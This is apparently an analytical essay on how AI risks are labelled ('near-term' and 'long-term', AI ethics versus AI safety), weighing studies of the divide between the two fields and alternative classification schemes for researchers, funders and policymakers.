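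Only 32 ethics and safety papers, fewer than 1%, attacked the other field's approach. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to do so (1.48% against 0.34%), for example by arguing that a focus on future threats obscures the harms of present systems. Such attacks are much rarer in the research literature than in opinion pieces, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that their collection doesn't cover social media and online forums, where hostility may be more common.

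The counts for the small groups are also the least certain. The researchers checked 272 papers by hand, and at first they agreed with the model only moderately. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the final agreement figure doesn't come from independent judgements. They drew only 100 of the 272 at random from the 3,373 papers the model had classified as disengaged. If just 2% of those 3,373 were misclassified, about 67 papers would be missing from the other three groups, which together have only 163.

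Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the fields share many problems, including how to explain a system's decisions, how to design benchmarks that aren't misleading, and how to prevent malicious use. Researchers who disagree about the importance of extinction can therefore work on the same problem without citing each other, which is a loss for both groups, whatever the cause.

### Whether the labels are to blame

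Neither study measured the effect of the words "near-term" and "long-term". Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by vocabulary such as "reward hacking", and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted them mostly by where they appeared. "Safety" also does not mean the same as "long-term". Much of the safety research in both collections is about making existing models robust, which is near-term work on almost any definition.

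Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh come closest to drawing a link when they write that the divide is "often a proxy" for the tension between present harms and long-term risks, but they list this among open problems and did not test it. Roytburg and Miller suppose that the distraction argument helps explain the separation they found, but they did not test this either.

The divide between the two communities has many other possible explanations. They have different conferences, university departments and funders, and they draw on different disciplines. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think that money, lobbying and geopolitics may be the main causes of the most hostile exchanges. The labels might also be a result of the divide, since people who already disagree need names for each other. Baum named the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" after watching them argue. Roytburg and Miller's collection of papers begins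 in 2020 and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection of ethics papers in 2018, but the labels had been spreading since about 2015, so neither collection can show whether the divide came before them.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments have the same limitation. They varied what people read about rather than the labels, so their results can't show whether the labels do harm.

### An experiment that would test the labels

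Researchers could test the labels' effect directly by randomly assigning each participant to read one of three versions of a short article, identical except for the labels. Every version would cover two problems, biased hiring software and loss of control over advanced AI, and include the same range of forecasts. One would call the problems "near-term" and "long-term", another would call them problems of "existing AI" and "much more capable AI", and the third would describe them without naming any category.

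The researchers would test for misunderstanding by asking when, according to the article, people might lose control of AI. Since every version contains the same forecasts, any difference in the answers would come from the labels. They would test for offence by describing a scientist who works on one of the problems, asking how far-sighted she seems, and asking participants who do such work whether they would accept the description for themselves. They would test for rivalry between the problems by having participants divide $10 million among hiring bias, loss of control, and something unrelated to AI, such as road safety. Without the last option, participants could give more to one AI problem only by giving less to the other, so the experiment would create the rivalry it was meant to detect.

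Detecting a fairly small effect, a fifth of a standard deviation, would take about 400 people per version, or 1,200 in total. It is easy to recruit that many members of the public, but a study of researchers would need about a quarter of Roytburg and Miller's 4,564 core authors to take part. That is ambitious, though below the 41% response rate Etzioni got from a much smaller group.

The results could support one of the critics' claims without supporting another. If readers of the labelled version were more likely to think that loss of control was distant, but divided the money as other readers did, the labels would be misleading but would not create a contest for funding. If the two groups gave the same answers, critics could still argue that reading one article can't have the same effect as ten years of using the labels.

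Testing that reply would require a change in real institutions. A research funder could send each potential applicant one of two versions of the same call for proposals, with or without the time labels, and count the proposals that seriously combine safety and ethics. These are likely to be rare, since critical bridging made up about 1.7% of papers in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection. If the rate were the same among proposals, the funder would need about 1,350 for each version to have a good chance of detecting a doubling, so the test would suit a large national funder better than a small foundation.

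## Whether the proposed alternatives do better

A funder that removed the time labels from its call for proposals would still need a way to sort what it received. Critics of the labels have suggested several alternatives. Others would keep the labels and change how researchers work together, which might make the terms matter less.

### The grid of capabilities and impacts

Prunkl and Whittlestone want to stop people confusing how advanced an AI system is with how far off its effects are. The grid on which they placed three research groups is mainly for sorting issues. Issues involving more advanced AI go further right, and issues with more distant effects go higher up.

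Hiring software that rejects qualified women this year goes in the bottom left corner, because both the software and the harm already exist. The top left is for distant effects of current AI, such as changes in what people regard as private. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* also belongs there, because it looks for routes to existential risk that "do not presuppose hypothetical future AI capabilities".

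The third issue, loss of control over superhuman AI, clearly goes on the right, but its vertical position is harder to decide. If it happens in 2060, it goes near the top. If it happens in 2029, people who go by when the effects begin would put it near the bottom, while those who go by how long the effects last would put it at the top.

Prunkl and Whittlestone accept that people can't place issues on an axis without making assumptions about unanswered questions, such as whether advanced AI threatens humanity's existence. They think the resulting arguments could be productive. This seems right, because two people who put loss of control at different points can quickly find out whether they disagree about a forecast or about what the axis means.

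The grid doesn't show why people choose their priorities, which Prunkl and Whittlestone also acknowledge. Their recommendations to authors deal with that.

- Authors should say whether "near-term" or "long-term" refers to impacts or capabilities, and treat either one as a spectrum.
- They should state the beliefs behind their projects. Allan Dafoe's research agenda says openly that it focuses on extreme risks, though Prunkl and Whittlestone would have liked him to explain why. Parson's group said that it chose intermediate impacts because its expertise was most relevant there and other people were paying them less attention.
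- They should try to understand why other researchers have different priorities. Conferences and journals could make room for that debate.

An author can follow the first recommendation in a few words, while the second may take a paragraph. Prunkl and Whittlestone give examples of good practice but no evidence that it reduces misunderstanding.

### Naming the fields instead

Häggström prefers the terms "AI ethics" and "AI safety". Neither includes a forecast, so nobody has to rename AI safety if superhuman AI arrives early. He grants that the terms are "fuzzy around the edges and overlap".

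However, the names "AI ethics" and "AI safety" don't make clear how the two fields differ. Häggström recounts a talk that Scott Aaronson, an expert on quantum computing, gave in November 2022, soon after he began a year's work on AI safety at OpenAI. Aaronson said that only months earlier he had thought the two terms were more or less synonymous, but he had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". If Aaronson couldn't tell the fields apart by their names, a newspaper reader probably can't either.

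Bristow and colleagues object to both "ethics" and "safety" as names. They find "ethics" misleading because protecting people in the distant future is also an ethical aim, and because people often take the word to mean a short list of flaws in AI models. If "safety" refers only to extinction, it implies that biased police software is not a safety matter for the people it harms. They also dislike "alignment", another name for the second field, because it can make a serious injustice sound like a technical fault. Yet they still use "Ethics" and "Alignment", capitalised, for the two stereotypes they criticise, because they needed names for them.

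The meaning of "AI safety" has also shifted. According to *alignment and safety part one what is ai safety*, by a founding research director of the UK's AI Security Institute, people adopted the term around 2015 to make work on extinction more respectable by grouping it with work such as preventing self-driving cars from crashing. Others later popularised "AI existential safety" to resist the broader meaning. People also used to divide AI safety into "short-term safety" and "long-term safety", whereas Häggström now contrasts AI safety with AI ethics.

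Harding and Kirk-Giannini found no consensus about what makes a research topic part of AI safety. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions. That definition would include software that discriminates by accident, which most people would assign to AI ethics.

Two names also leave many people out. Bristow and colleagues list security professionals, regulators, open-source developers and several other groups with their own views of AI. Häggström wants ethics and safety researchers to join forces against another group, the accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible.

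### Sorting by severity

*The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), sorts risks by how bad they could get. Individual and local risks affect particular people or communities, as when a lender's software treats some applicants unfairly. Catastrophic risks affect about 10% of the world's population but leave humanity able to recover. Existential risks are the most severe level.

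This fixes one fault of the time labels, because a disaster can be catastrophic whether it happens next year or in 2070. But the middle level needs a clearer boundary. Grey and Segerie describe catastrophic risks as affecting ten per cent of the world's population, which is roughly 800 million people, but they also write that such risks affect "millions to billions". A faulty welfare system that harmed 50 million people would be catastrophic only by the second description.

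Whether an event reaches the 10% level also depends on what counts as being affected. The 1918 flu pandemic, one of their historical examples, killed 50 to 100 million of the world's roughly 1.8 billion people. That is between 3% and 6%, so the pandemic reaches 10% only if people who fell ill count too. The 2025 expert survey described earlier set a much lower threshold for "catastrophic", at a million deaths, so readers can't assume the word means the same thing in different publications.

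Grey and Segerie also sort risks by cause. They distinguish misuse by people, misalignment (AI that pursues goals nobody intended) and systemic risks, which arise as AI becomes part of economies and political systems. This could help an official work out who should act. They admit that many risks have several causes, and cite an analysis of over 1,600 documented risks, many of which did not fit neatly into one category.

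They also suggest that sorting by severity helps people see which risks "demand immediate attention versus longer-term preparation", but people can't tell this from severity without also forecasting when the risks might arise. They argue that people must prevent existential catastrophes in advance because nobody could learn from one afterwards. That is a good reason to act early, but an official would still need to know how soon the danger might arrive.

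### Four tests

We can judge the time labels and the three other sorting schemes by the same four criteria: whether each term has one meaning, whether a classification stays correct as time passes, whether each issue has one place, and whether the wording is neutral towards the people who work on each issue. The verdicts below are matters of judgement.

The table gives the time labels a slight advantage. Its entries for them apply when an author has chosen one of the six dimensions in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* and stated a reference date and cut-offs, while its entries for the other schemes are based on the versions their proponents published.

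| Scheme | One meaning | Stable as time passes | One place per issue | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three time labels, precisely defined | Yes, for readers who know the definition | Partly | Partly | No |
| Capabilities and impacts grid | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| AI ethics and AI safety | No | Partly | No | No |
| Severity levels | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |

**One meaning.** A precise definition gives a time label one meaning, but only for people who read the definition. The grid only partly meets this criterion because "impacts" could refer to when effects begin or how long they last. The 10% threshold for severity is similarly ambiguous. Proponents could clarify either scheme in a sentence or two. Giving "AI safety" a single meaning would be much harder because researchers, conferences and government institutes have already used the name in different senses.

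**Stability.** If an author defines the time labels by date, issues still drift towards the near-term as the years pass. Labels defined by capability last longer, since a system at a fixed level of capability doesn't change category. One end of the grid is "current" AI, so an issue that belonged in the middle in 2020 may belong at that end in 2026. The names of the fields don't depend on forecasts, but their meanings have shifted. Severity is the most stable, because extinction would be just as bad in 2040 as it would be now, even if people change their minds about which risks could cause it.

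**One place per issue.** To give every issue a single time label, authors have to divide some issues into parts. The same is true of severity labels. "Cyberattacks" has no single level, because a cyberattack might close one hospital or cut off power to a continent. On the grid, an author can draw an area instead of a point, as Prunkl and Whittlestone did for research groups. This records the overlap accurately, but someone counting issues would still have to decide which corner an issue belongs in. Dividing an issue doesn't help when the labels are the names of fields, such as ethics and safety. When hiring software discriminates by accident, the same fault is both an ethical problem and a safety problem.

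**Neutral wording.** "Near-term" can suggest short-sightedness even when carefully defined. Calling one group "ethics" and the other "safety" can imply that neither cares about the other's concern. The grid is more neutral, since nobody is likely to take "current capabilities, distant impacts" as an insult. Severity levels are meant to rank harms, but someone wrongly jailed because of a face-recognition error may resent seeing the case on the lowest level. Bristow and colleagues note that some ethics researchers also use "existential" for threats to the existence of particular people or communities.

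Neither the grid nor the severity levels fail any test outright, but the grid is the only scheme that needs a diagram or a long phrase.

### Regrouping researchers

Baum proposed in 2018 to divide people by why they want to develop AI into intellectualists, who want it as an intellectual achievement, and societalists, who want it for its effects on society. Societalists would include both presentists who worry about discrimination and futurists who worry about superintelligence, and Baum hoped the two would stop arguing with each other.

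The US National Science Foundation judges grant proposals by their intellectual merit and their broader impacts, but Baum says scientists often consider the impacts less important. In response, he wants AI researchers to regard benefiting society as a normal part of their job. He would start with present problems, because researchers are easier to interest in those. Some might then begin to think about future generations, and others might keep their concern for society when AI that is now distant becomes the AI they work on.

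This depends on the norm lasting. Baum points out that norms against slavery and racism have lasted, but that doesn't show that this one would.

He also sees common ground in technical research that applies to any AI, and in policy, where officials who learn about AI by regulating present systems will be better prepared for later ones. He repeats a suggestion to write rules in general terms, such as "choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society". A rule like that would never go out of date, but a regulator could hardly tell whether a company had broken it.

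Baum illustrated his regrouping by rewriting the passage in which Kate Crawford called fears about superintelligence a distraction. In his version, the distraction is celebrating AI purely as a scientific triumph, and a possible existential threat appears alongside inequality as a reason for concern. This still criticizes one group, the people who celebrate AI as science, and that group is less important in 2026. The companies that build the most advanced AI do so largely to sell it, a motive that neither of Baum's groups covers. He also expects societalists, who focus on AI's effects on society, to keep disagreeing about which effects matter most, as people do in ordinary politics, so a funder would still have to choose between them.

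### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

In *Bridging the Gap*, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas assume that people will disagree. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same decision without agreeing on why. They recommend such agreements when a practical problem is urgent and the disagreement is unlikely to end soon. They say agreements of this kind helped make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

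Stix and Maas sketch four areas where this could work for AI. Both camps might support norms against carelessly publishing research that criminals could misuse, presentists because of fraud and misinformation today and futurists because of what people could do with far more capable systems. Both might also support restricting tools that secretly shape what people believe. A presentist might object to companies manipulating their customers, while a futurist might fear that one generation could use such tools to impose its values on all later ones. The other two areas are disinformation and military AI. Activists and lawyers from both camps had already worked together on military AI for years. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the two fields share problems such as preventing malicious use, which suggests that more agreements like these may be possible.

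Some historical evidence supports the idea that experts have more influence on policy when they are united. Stix and Maas think nanotechnology researchers may have lost a chance to influence policy because of a public quarrel in the early 2000s. By contrast, biologists agreed on standards for genetic engineering at a conference in 1975, and scientists who united against missile defences helped make a treaty possible in 1972. But these are only three selected cases, and they differed in many ways besides how united the experts were.

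Stix and Maas acknowledge that the agreement may be brittle. Suppose both camps support compulsory testing of large AI models, one to find bias and the other to find dangerous capabilities. If dangerous capabilities then turn up in small models, the second camp will want to extend the law to them, but the first may see no reason to. Stix and Maas also acknowledge that an agreement is a stopgap and might end a conversation that would have led both camps to a better policy.

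The worst outcome is a vague agreement, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which anyone can accept because it commits nobody to anything. So Stix and Maas want agreements about specific measures, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. They also admit that their proposal assumes that AI policy is urgent and that the underlying debate is intractable. A reader might dispute either assumption.

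### Separating risks from the politics of risk

In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023), Sætra and Danaher think people often argue about two questions at once: how likely and harmful a risk is, and what happens politically when people talk about it. Someone could believe that AI might cause extinction and still suspect technology executives of raising the subject to avoid regulation. If people kept these questions apart, they would no longer mistake evidence about the executives' motives for evidence about the danger.

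Sætra and Danaher suggest evaluating risks with the kind of matrix that companies use, which plots likelihood against impact. They tentatively rate runaway AI that causes extinction as low in likelihood and very high in impact, and bias as extremely likely but lower in potential impact. A company can then tolerate a risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it, so people can acknowledge a risk without agreeing to spend money on it.

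They compare this to a chemicals company that faces spills now and a threat to its whole business later. Competent managers would plan for both. The comparison is partly fair, but those managers share an employer and a budget, and someone has the authority to settle their arguments.

The matrix also depends on numbers that nobody can measure. With a population of 8 billion, a 0.1% chance of extinction gives 8 million expected deaths, while a chance a thousand times smaller gives 8,000. An official who ranked risks this way could put runaway AI far above or far below road accidents, depending on whose estimate she used. The matrix would at least show her exactly where the experts disagree.

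Some critics would refuse to fill in the matrix. They see the choice of which risks to measure as already political, and some reject the idea that risks can be objective at all. Sætra and Danaher cite the linguist Emily Bender, who has said that people who warn of existential risk are "not natural allies" of those concerned with present harms. Sætra and Danaher doubt that these critics would agree on a matrix, but see a slim chance of the kind of narrow alliance Stix and Maas propose, on matters such as audits of algorithms.

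Bristow and colleagues suggest that researchers can say publicly when they agree with the other side, as Narayanan did when he withdrew the distraction argument. This doesn't require the camps to meet. Governments can also give different teams responsibility for different concerns, so that no single office has to rank them all.

### Brevity, timing and purpose

AlgorithmWatch needed only half a sentence to say which risks it takes seriously using the time labels. With the grid, it would have to describe several combinations of capabilities and impacts. Stating one's assumptions also takes a lot of space, but severity levels and the names of the fields are about as short as the time labels.

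The alternatives are also less help in deciding when to act. An official who learns that a risk is existential, or that it belongs to AI safety, doesn't know whether to start this year. The vertical axis of the grid refers to time, but Prunkl and Whittlestone put no dates on it. By contrast, when they recommend studying "medium-term" impacts, they give the example of what different sectors might look like in 5 to 10 years, which gives an official a period to plan around. Even with a dated label, an official also needs to know how long the preparations will take.

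A ministry that schedules legislation therefore has good reason to keep time labels, provided it updates them. The grid would suit a research funder looking for neglected subjects, because an empty corner is easy to see. Severity levels are more useful to an emergency-planning agency, because they indicate how large a response it might need. Field names are enough for a conference organiser, who mainly wants the right people to come.

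Baum's regrouping is most useful to a university deciding what to teach future AI researchers. A company's board could use Sætra and Danaher's matrix, since the board has the authority to choose a response. Campaigners who need a legislative majority this year would probably gain more from the kind of agreement Stix and Maas describe than from any new set of categories.
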